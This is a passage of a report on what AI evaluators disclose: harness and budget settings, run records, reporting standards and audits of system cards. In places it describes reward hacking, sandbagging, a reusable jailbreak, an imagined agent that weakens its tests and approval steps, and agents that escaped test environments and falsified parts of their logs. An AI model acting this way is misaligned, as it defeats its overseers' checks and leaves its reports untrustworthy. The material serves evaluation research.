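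Canada's federal department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED) has published shorter guidance for all kinds of evaluators. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that they disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest. It recommends that the amount of disclosure depend on the system's risk and potential impact, and warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming.

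ISED recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so the model may be no worse than one that answers 87. The interval covers only chance, so readers could not tell from it that the two models had run in different harnesses.

### Laws and codes

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, though the public may get only a summary. The report describes how they ran and scored the relevant evaluations, how they elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources the evaluators had.

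Appendix 3 of that chapter requires the tests themselves to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Signatories must also try to avoid underestimating a model because of weak elicitation or sandbagging.

The model report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples let the AI Office check part of the evidence itself, but five are likely to miss a rare problem. If 10% of an agent's runs contained a reward hack, the chance that at least one of the five did would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

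California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish certain information when they release a model. They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a model card or system card. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly hid a decisive confounder might break that rule, but the law doesn't list test conditions that developers must disclose.

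### Which confounders the documents cover

The table compares six of these documents. "Required" means a report must cover the confounder to follow the document in full, even if following the document is voluntary. "Suggested" means the document covers only part of the confounder, asks for it only at a higher level of compliance, or recommends checking for it without clearly asking for the result.

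| Document | Status | Harness | Budget | Contamination | Reward hacking | Evaluation awareness | Broken items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019) | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| STREAM | Voluntary | Required | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| OpenAI's playbook | Voluntary | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
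| International Network | Voluntary | Absent | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Required | Suggested |
| ISED | Voluntary | Suggested | Absent | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Suggested |
| SB 53 | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. STREAM gets "required" for broken items because it covers quality control of the grading criteria, which would catch an answer key that rejects correct work but might miss an impossible task. The Network gets "required" for evaluation awareness because it tells evaluators to report any awareness that the model puts into words. ISED gets "suggested" for the harness because it asks for any settings that could affect the results and says that complex systems need a lot of detail. The EU code is hard to mark because its general requirement of internal validity could cover nearly every confounder in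 the table without naming it.

Only the playbook covers all six confounders, and it comes from a company with a stake in the results. The only binding document in the table doesn't cover any of them. Even the playbook leaves some important details to the evaluator, such as how many transcripts the reviewers should read and whether to estimate the share of reward hacks they would have caught.

### What evaluators can reasonably withhold

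Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, may contain questions and answers that would help someone make one. ISED recommends describing how the testers created and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and sharing the real questions only with vetted recipients.

Attack methods are a similar case. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used Codex to build a harness that inserted a reusable jailbreak, a pattern of text that gets around safeguards, and kept it in place across turns. OpenAI's playbook describes what the harness did but does not print the jailbreak. Readers learn that the attack needed more than a simple prompt, which matters for interpreting the result, but they can't copy it.

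Publishing test questions invites contamination, so ISED wants evaluators to keep back a large part of each dataset. The private questions can then serve as a check. Suppose an evaluator publishes 400 of 500 questions, chosen at random, and a later model scores 85% on those and 70% on the 100 private ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.85 × 0.15/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) ≈ 0.049

The 95% margin is about 10 points, so a gap of 15 points would be strong evidence that the public questions had leaked into training. Testing a closed model means sending the private questions to the developer's servers, so they stay private only if the developer does not keep them.

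Trade secret claims are harder to judge from outside, because withholding the information mainly protects the developer. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, as well as information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. OpenAI's list of what reports should include is also "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", with no test of how serious a concern must be.

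These reasons justify only limited secrecy. A report can usually give the token limit, the number of runs and the number of confirmed reward hacks without helping anyone build a weapon or leaking test questions. If a developer wants to keep its harness secret, it can also publish the model's score in a public harness, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the secret one.

ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive details, and the developer may need the full findings to fix its model. The public therefore has to rely on what the trusted bodies say about material it cannot see.

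### Attestation

When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety or security institute. The report then includes a statement from that party. Developers can do this for any STREAM item when they reasonably believe that publishing it would be against the public interest.

Readers learn very little from an attestation that an institute "reviewed the withheld material." They would learn much more if the institute stated that it had read 200 randomly chosen transcripts, seen the full harness, and found no withheld detail that would change the claim that the model cannot carry out a certain attack. Readers would also need the facts that belong on an Audit Card, such as who paid the institute, how long it had for the review, and whether the developer could edit or block its statement.

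Even a good attestation cannot replace public scrutiny, because the institute looks only for the problems it thinks of and sees only what the developer chooses to show it. Access to the stored runs let Liu, an outside researcher, find the grading error in HAL's airline test. An institute that had checked only HAL's settings would probably have approved the score.

An attestation also doesn't let readers compare results. If two developers withhold their harnesses and a different institute vouches for each, both attestations may be accurate, but nobody will know how much of the gap between the models' scores comes from the harnesses. To find out, one institute would need access to both models so it could run them in the same harness.

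## Harness specifications and run records

To compare two system cards, a reader has to find the harness, budget and scoring details in each and match them by hand. Evaluators can instead publish these details as structured data, with a fixed name for every setting, so that software can match them. A harness specification contains the settings, and a run record adds what happened when the evaluator used them, ideally with a transcript of every attempt.

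### A record for an invented test

This record describes an agent that made three attempts at each of 500 tasks.

```json
{
  "model": "model-a-2026-08-14",
  "host": "developer's own interface",
  "harness": {"name": "example-agent", "commit": "4f9c2e1"},
  "tools": ["shell", "file_editor"],
  "network_access": {"stated": "none", "observed": "none"},
  "context": {"limit_tokens": 200000, "compaction": "on"},
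  "retries_per_failed_tool_call": 3,
  "limits_per_attempt": {"tokens": 10000000, "minutes": 60},
  "scorer": {"name": "hidden-tests", "version": "2.1"},
  "attempts_per_task": 3,
  "results": {"started": 1500, "graded": 1425, "passed": 1095}
}
```

The commit identifies the exact version of the harness's code. Everything above the last line is the specification, and a full run record would also link to the 1,500 transcripts.

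The last line lets readers check how the evaluator calculated the score. The agent passed 1,095 of 1,500 attempts, or 73.0%. Excluding the 75 ungraded attempts would raise the score to 76.8%, and a reader who saw only that figure could not tell that attempts had been left out.

Separate names for similar settings also prevent misreadings. In prose, "three retries" could mean that the harness repeats a failed tool call or that the agent gets three fresh attempts at the task. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, an agent that needs only one success in three attempts will solve 87.5% of tasks instead of 50%.

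If a second model's record showed a 30-minute limit and no compaction, a program could immediately list both differences, but it could not determine how much they affected the scores.

### Formats in use

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes product harnesses such as Claude Code, which control an agent's work for a user, from evaluation harnesses, which hand out tasks and score the outputs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a harness of the second kind, the LM Evaluation Harness, which is a library of tests for language models.

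Depending on the task, the library either has the model write an answer or measures the probability the model assigns to each listed answer. The same model can score differently under the two methods, so a benchmark's name does not fully identify the test. Each task therefore has a version number, which the maintainers raise when they change something that could affect scores.

Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, also runs agents. For each evaluation, it logs the task, model and settings, along with the messages, tool calls and score for every sample. An outsider with this log can often regrade the answers without rerunning the model.

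Evaluation tools format their logs differently. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition of AI evaluation researchers, provides a shared schema that specifies the fields in a log and the kind of value each can hold. Converters translate logs from tools such as Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness into this schema, but they cannot recover settings that the original tool never stored.

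The EvalEval Coalition asks developers to report their results to the database and to disclose sampling settings, reasoning budget, output length, harness and version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. Evaluation Cards, the framework with 28 fields per benchmark, already draws on the database. According to the Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, the framework leaves missing values blank and publishes corrections as new versions, so researchers can cite a dated snapshot that will not change. The Coalition also warns that a well-documented result is reproducible only in principle until someone reproduces it.

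### The Harness Card

Every Eval Ever stores results of all kinds. Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a more specific record, a Harness Card, so that readers can tell when a gap between two scores might be due to differences between the harnesses.

They do not expect better models to remove the need for such a card. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but the harness still determines how soon it receives notice of a failed tool call.

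The card has seven layers. The right-hand column shows how Zhang and colleagues filled in the card for the most elaborate harness in their experiment.

| Layer | Some of the required details | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, step and time limits | Docker container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Tool list, format of error messages | Tools relevant to the task; structured errors |
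| Context | Length limit, compression, retrieval | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; five earlier steps retrieved |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping rule, rollback | Up to three tries; return to one of the last three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs and checkpoints | Full logs; last 10 checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's work | Self-check at each step; validation of outputs |
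| Governance | Permissions, human approval | List of permitted actions |

The seven-line card is easy to read but incomplete. The full specification of the same experiment takes 25 rows, including one on empty submissions. The minimal harness accepted them and the other two rejected them, so an agent that submitted nothing by mistake may have had another chance in only two of the three harnesses. The card also has no field for the scorer's version or the number of attempts per task, and a reader would need both to interpret the score.

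Zhang and colleagues think a comparison of models needs more than disclosure, and they accept two designs. In a locked-harness design, every model runs in the same specified harness. In a factorial design, at least two models each run in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, scoring, interface settings and stopping rules.

They want evaluators who use a factorial design to report how much each model's score varies across harnesses, how much scores vary across models within each harness, and how often the ranking flips. In their experiment, each of the three models came first in one of the three harnesses. The leads were 0.5 to 2.5 points on 100 tasks, too small to show which model would do better on other tasks.

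They also recommend a statistic called partial eta squared, which compares the interaction between model and harness with the variation between repeated runs:

η² = SS(interaction) / (SS(interaction) + SS(runs))

The scores they published for each run give a value of about 0.92. The interaction explained only about 9% of the variation in that experiment, but a reader could easily take the value to mean 92%. The formula leaves out the harness and model effects, and repeated runs differed by at most one point, so even a modest interaction looks large compared with the differences between runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that the statistic is biased upwards in small experiments and want evaluators to report the number of ranking flips with it.

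A small factorial test can be cheap. The final runs for all nine pairs of model and harness cost about $216. The smallest valid design needs four of those pairs (GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, each in the minimal and full harnesses), which cost about $91. Tests with more tasks or longer attempts would cost more.

### Changes made during a run

A Harness Card describes one configuration, but some agents can now edit their own tools and settings as they work. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off that tool's approval step. Each change might look minor on its own, but by the end the agent has more authority and faces weaker checks than the published configuration suggests.

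The specification divides the harness into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, verification, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. Sandboxing and permissions are separate components because each can fail while the other works. An agent may delete files without permission while staying inside its sandbox, and an approval rule cannot contain a program that has already escaped.

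For each release of a harness, the specification requires 12 fields. These are the harness's name, its version, the models it runs, the eight components, and a list of what may and may not change. Each run adds three more:

- the configuration at the start
- a log of material changes
- the configuration and outcome at the end

A change is material if it alters one of the eight components, the choice of model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The log records the old and new values, who requested the change, whether anyone authorised it, how long it lasted and whether someone reversed it. For example, an entry might show that the rule for writing files changed from "ask" to "allow" at step 212, at the agent's request and without authorisation, and stayed that way until the run ended.

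Gertler and colleagues want software to generate the specification from the actual configuration, because a separate document soon goes out of date. But an agent that can switch off an approval step may also be able to keep that change out of the log. They therefore want the log stored where the agent cannot write to it, and want evaluators to compare it with independent observations of the system.

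In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. An independent investigation found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined were false in places, with recorded commands that differed from those the agents had run. The falsifications were small in scale, and the investigators did not establish that any agent had succeeded in altering earlier entries.

The two proposals date from May and October 2026, and neither names a developer or leaderboard that has adopted it. Gertler and colleagues used public documentation to fill in the release fields for an illustrative Claude Code configuration, but Claude Code does not produce the three run-level records in the form they propose. They found no law that requires a common harness record. They think adoption is most likely to come from leaderboards that refuse entries without such a record, or from large buyers that make it a condition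 of purchase. Their evidence for the eight components comes from coding agents, so the list may need changes for other kinds of work.

### Standard, in-house and pre-chosen harnesses

A complete specification identifies the evaluator's harness, but the choice of harness still limits what the score can show. This table combines OpenAI's advice with that of Zhang and colleagues.

| Harness | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
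|---|---|---|
| One standard harness for every model | Model A beats model B in this harness | The harness may suit one model better |
| Each developer's own harness | Product A beats product B, or a system can reach a certain level with strong elicitation | The score does not isolate the model |
| A set of harnesses chosen before testing | Model A beats model B across this set | More runs, and the result depends on who chose the set |

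Evaluators need to choose the set of harnesses before they see the scores. Suppose a model does equally well in five harnesses, and chance variation gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 2.3 points (1.16 × 2) above the model's true level. A developer that published only the highest score would gain those points by luck, even if it specified the harness perfectly. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this kind of selection.

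OpenAI thinks that building a special harness for every system and task would best draw out each system's abilities, but considers this impractical. METR's workable compromise is to use a small set of reusable harnesses, with the same tasks and scoring, within each batch of time-horizon estimates.

A developer's own harness is also the right choice for testing a claim about how its product behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked systems outside the scope of a test. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with its product's harness and system prompt. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies to one evaluation. If it is right, a safety result for the product would be weak evidence about the same model in a customer's harness.

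### METR's move to Inspect

Evaluators sometimes have to change their software, and the new results may then not be comparable with earlier ones. In January 2026, METR moved its time-horizon tests from Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023, to Inspect. It enlarged its task set at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of the two changes.

METR separated them by running five models on the original tasks on both platforms. The table gives the estimated time horizons in minutes.

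| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The time horizons have wide margins of error, so METR also compared each model's scores on the two platforms task by task, which is more precise. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, and METR suspects they were sensitive to differences in the harness, including the prompts. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by a third.

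METR then ran three models on the enlarged set of tasks on both platforms. o3's estimate was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect, and the other two models' estimates each differed by a minute between platforms. The new platform therefore probably had little effect on the published trend, though five models are too few to rule out a larger effect on other models.

This check mattered because METR's estimate of AI progress changed with the new version. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old estimates and every 131 days on the new ones. METR could show readers who might have suspected the software that the change came mainly from the tasks and random noise. It also published the data behind both versions.

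METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the earlier version. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, the oldest needed major changes to the harness, and others had been too weak at release to affect the trend much. For the longest trend line, METR combined the new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and marked the old points on its chart.

### Searching old runs for a fault

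Evaluators can also use run records to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the test was run. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached real systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its stored cyber evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day. In six runs, models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

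A sample of records would probably have missed these runs. If Anthropic had kept 1,000 of the 141,006 at random, the chance that at least one of the six would be among them is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1000 ≈ 4%

The stated settings would not have revealed the fault either. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and believed this was true, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A specification copied from the test plan would have repeated the error, so the invented record above lists stated and observed network access separately.

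In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

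Having the transcripts also let Anthropic correct its own interpretation, which a summary of its first conclusions would not have allowed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had called their surroundings a simulation. After reading the transcripts more closely and rerunning the models from various points in them, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

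All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluator. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* also linked Irregular's test environment to incidents at OpenAI and Meta. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, which it had already fixed.

Outsiders cannot easily check that account. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and a critic told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. Irregular declined to tell The Record whether the fault had affected any other customers.

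A commentary in SC Media proposes that buyers require a dated record of every run, listing the environment's version and actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared the environment, and where the evaluator keeps the evidence. An evaluator that later finds a fault can look up every run that used the affected version. The commentary also proposes that contracts entitle customers to the result of that search, even when the fault was found in someone else's test. An evaluator could report this without revealing one customer's results to another.

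### What records leave out

A developer may regard its harness as a trade secret. Gertler and colleagues accept that a public specification can omit source code and private prompts and give their hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Readers can use hashes to confirm that two runs had the same prompt, but not to learn what the prompt was. Gertler and colleagues want evaluators to keep the original files so that authorised reviewers can check them.

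Even a complete specification covers only what the evaluator can see. A company that hosts a model may change its servers without changing the model's name. Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* reports that the results of an identical test changed by as much as 10% to 15% from one day to the next. Scale, which helps companies evaluate their agents, attributes the variation to changes by the providers and to servers processing many users' requests together. Its evidence comes from one chatbot project in which language models did the grading, and the post promotes Scale's own remedy, so the figure may not be typical. Evaluators can detect some hidden changes by repeating a few fixed tasks alongside each new test and recording the date.

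Once a developer withdraws a model, outside researchers can't run it in a new harness, however well the old record describes the test. METR ran two older models on its new tasks in Vivaria but could never test them in Inspect because their developer had withdrawn them. Researchers can still use a stored transcript to regrade an answer or look for reward hacking.

Keeping transcripts costs money. A set of 481 million transcripts averaging 100 kilobytes each would take up about 48 terabytes, and transcripts of long agent runs can be much larger. A large developer can afford this, but a small evaluator may delete its logs before anyone finds a fault. Transcripts can also contain personal data or passwords, so evaluators cannot simply publish them all. Anthropic released one of its incident transcripts with light redactions and initially held back the others to protect the affected organisations.

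A complete record also does not show that a benchmark measures the right thing. Even if a report included the exact version of every test and the full transcript of every attempt, the flawed SWE-bench Verified tests described earlier would still reject correct fixes and distort the score.

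## What published reports disclose in practice

Several groups have checked how often evaluators fill in reporting formats, some by scanning thousands of published results with software and others by reading a few reports closely. All of them found large gaps, although a scan can't always distinguish an unpublished detail from one the software missed.

### A scan of 100,000 results

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards, their framework with 28 fields per benchmark, to results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They report a total of 101,843 results in their abstract and 101,955 in their main text. Thirty organisations had contributed results, which the software took from the shared database that *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

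The software grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each one for the few settings that the framework lists as essential for a re-run. Only 1,763 combinations (3.5%) had them all. The maximum number of output tokens was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing. The missing limits matter most, because budget affects scores much more than temperature does.

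Developers appeared to disclose less than outside evaluators. The database had results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators' results included 16.6% of the basic settings (temperature and maximum tokens), and the developers' results included 0.0%.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, so most scores can't be checked against a second source. In most cases that party was an outsider. Developers were the only source most often on agent benchmarks, where the harness matters most (15.1% of results, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks).

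### Undisclosed, or lost in collection

If a developer stated the temperature in a long system card and nobody copied it into the database, the software counts it as missing. A result of exactly 0.0% across 180 pairs makes it likely that some disclosures were lost this way. Some developers may well have disclosed nothing, but it would be surprising if none had ever published a temperature or a token limit.

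Differences in how scores are collected could also explain part of the gap between developers and outsiders. Many outside evaluators use tools that log the temperature automatically, and converters can copy it from the log. A developer's score is more likely to come from a web page or leaderboard as a bare number. Outsiders' records also lose details during collection. One sample record from the HELM leaderboard lists both the harness version and the host as "unknown", although HELM is a public project and someone could probably look up the version.

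Reuel and colleagues accept that the database is not a complete census, but argue that any platform using the same sources would find the same gaps. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the original documents have those gaps. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* says the project treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". This is unfair to a developer whose disclosure never reached the database. Reading the original documents for a sample of the 180 pairs would show how many of the gaps are in the documents themselves.

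The figure for benchmark documentation has a similar problem. The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to filling 3 of the 28 fields. Many of the fields come from benchmark cards, which a language model generates from papers and online catalogues. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card averaged 93% and those without averaged 11%.

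The median is low mainly because two thirds of the benchmarks have no card. If the software generated cards for 107 more benchmarks, just over half would have one, and the median could rise to around 90% without any benchmark designer publishing anything new. The 10.7% figure fairly describes what the database holds, but it is weak evidence of how well designers document their benchmarks.

Close reading nevertheless suggests that many of the gaps in disclosure are real. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) searched technical reports, model cards, release posts and code repositories for details of three models' test results. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not determine the metric or the prompting method for any of 13 benchmark scores. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they could not find the metric for 6 of 11 scores.

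They found more for OLMo 2, an open model, but often had to look up the metrics in the benchmarks' own papers and websites. The model's safety result was a single average across six datasets, so a good score on one could hide a bad score on another. Three models from 2024 and 2025 are too few to estimate how common these gaps are. But people who looked for basic facts in all the likely places did not find them, so faulty software cannot be the whole explanation.

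### Why disagreement is 7% or 52%

Reuel and colleagues also checked how often different parties' scores for the same model differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale. They report two rates, 7.2% and 51.9%, calculated from the same data with different denominators.

The 7.2% is a share of all pairs of model and benchmark that more than one party reported. These are 1.8% of 49,865 pairs, or about 900, and roughly 65 of them had a disagreement. The 51.9% is a share of the cases where at least two organisations reported the same metric:

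94 / 181 ≈ 51.9%

Most of the 900 pairs have no scores that the software can compare. For example, one party may have reported accuracy on the whole benchmark and another on only one part of it. The 181 comparable cases can cover at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 pairs could not have been flagged. The 7.2% counts these pairs as agreeing, so it greatly underestimates how often two measurements of the same thing differ.

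The 51.9% figure is closer to what most readers want to know, but it may be too high. The software sometimes mismatches benchmark names, so some of the disagreements may be between scores on different tests. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which alone can move a score that far on a small test.

It can also be unclear which model was tested. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, the database lists a score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. If so, readers would need the model's full name to explain the gap, and details of the temperature or harness would not explain it.

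Neither percentage applies to the 98.2% of pairs with a single reporter. Evaluators may retest a model because its published score looks doubtful, which would make disagreement more common among retested models, or because the test is popular and easy to run, which would probably make it less common.

### Three system cards against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers graded each criterion independently, then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their grades to the companies for comment.

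For 16 criteria, at least one report met the minimum level on at least one test. No report met that level for the other seven. The paper counts 23 criteria in this tally and 28 elsewhere, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and each report did worse alone. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 criteria on any test, and Google's met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. These counts include partly met criteria.

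Developers also left out different things. All three reported results on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work with viruses. Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have reported what it left out, since at least one of the others did.

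The seven unmet criteria include a full description of elicitation, an example question, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The missing elicitation details are the most serious of these gaps for a claim of safety, because stronger elicitation might have raised a low score above the danger threshold. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold these details to avoid helping attackers or competitors, or may not have thought to include them.

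An example question would help most when a test is private. Anthropic's report described one such test only as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps for making them. Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for isolated facts or for a workable plan. The number of questions does at least show that the score was imprecise, since a score of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points.

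The grading has some weaknesses. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and only one did the first assessment of Google's report. They expect reasonable people would disagree with some of their grades. The study also covers only three reports, all from before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed and called for the same analysis of newer reports.

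### The Virology Capabilities Test

In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test. A reader would probably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology problems. But when SecureBio later ran both models in a different answer format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended format requires the model to identify every correct answer, which is much harder. On a question with five options, a random guess at one correct answer will be right 20% of the time, but a random guess at the full set will be right only about 3% of the time, because there are 31 possible sets. A model that partly understands a problem may also find one correct answer and miss another, which only the harder format would detect.

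Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached a point where it could no longer separate the models. That is plausible, but 59% is far below a perfect score, so this explanation would require many questions that neither model could answer. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and chance may have played a part. The comparison shows that the tie disappeared under another reasonable method, but it does not establish exactly why.

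OpenAI's report disclosed that the test was "single select multiple choice" but gave no indication of how much the format mattered. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the report came out, so OpenAI could not have been expected to follow it. However, OpenAI could have run both formats, or warned that an easier one might hide a difference. It gave a clear explanation of this kind when it changed the format of ProtocolQA.

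The answer format also complicates comparisons with people. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, and Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three, which made the results look much more worrying. The human baseline filled a gap in Google's report, but it also introduced a new confounder, because on the virology test the experts had answered in the harder format and Gemini in the easier one, according to a note under the paper's chart.

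### Scores for companies as a whole

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, which cover far more than test results and include whether companies disclose the wages they pay for data labour. The average score was 37 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025.

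The fall in scores could reflect changes to the index as well as greater secrecy among companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. It also scored 13 companies instead of 14, and four of the 13 were new to the index.

The new companies cannot explain the fall alone. Suppose the other nine had again averaged 58, and let y be the average of the four newcomers. Then

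(9 × 58 + 4y) / 13 = 40

This gives y = −0.5, which is impossible. If those nine were typical of the 2024 group, their scores must have fallen. The averages don't show whether they fell because the nine disclosed less or because the indicators became stricter. To separate the two effects, someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators.

Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own transparency for the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) states that the index's team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company knows where to find its own disclosures and may mention facts it had not published, so the two groups' scores may not be comparable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*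 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names across the documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Information about a model's use appeared under 97 different names. A person can usually recognise that two headings mean the same thing, but software that searches for one may record the section as missing when it appears under the other. Inconsistent headings may therefore explain some of the blanks in large scans.

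One study scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, giving nearly half the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI reached about 80%, while most others fell below 60%. Anthropic's Opus 4 report, however, met fewer than half of STREAM's criteria on its best-documented test. These results don't contradict each other, because they cover different documents and use different criteria. Since a developer could truthfully advertise either figure, a compliance percentage means little unless readers know which criteria were used.

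### One model in two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the benchmark, published that score along with another of 62.7%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves. Before launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for puzzle ability. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

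ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. Between moves, it keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction to shorten long histories. An agent that has worked out how a door opens can therefore keep that reasoning even if it wrote no note.

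ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The last column is the difference between the two scores, in points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

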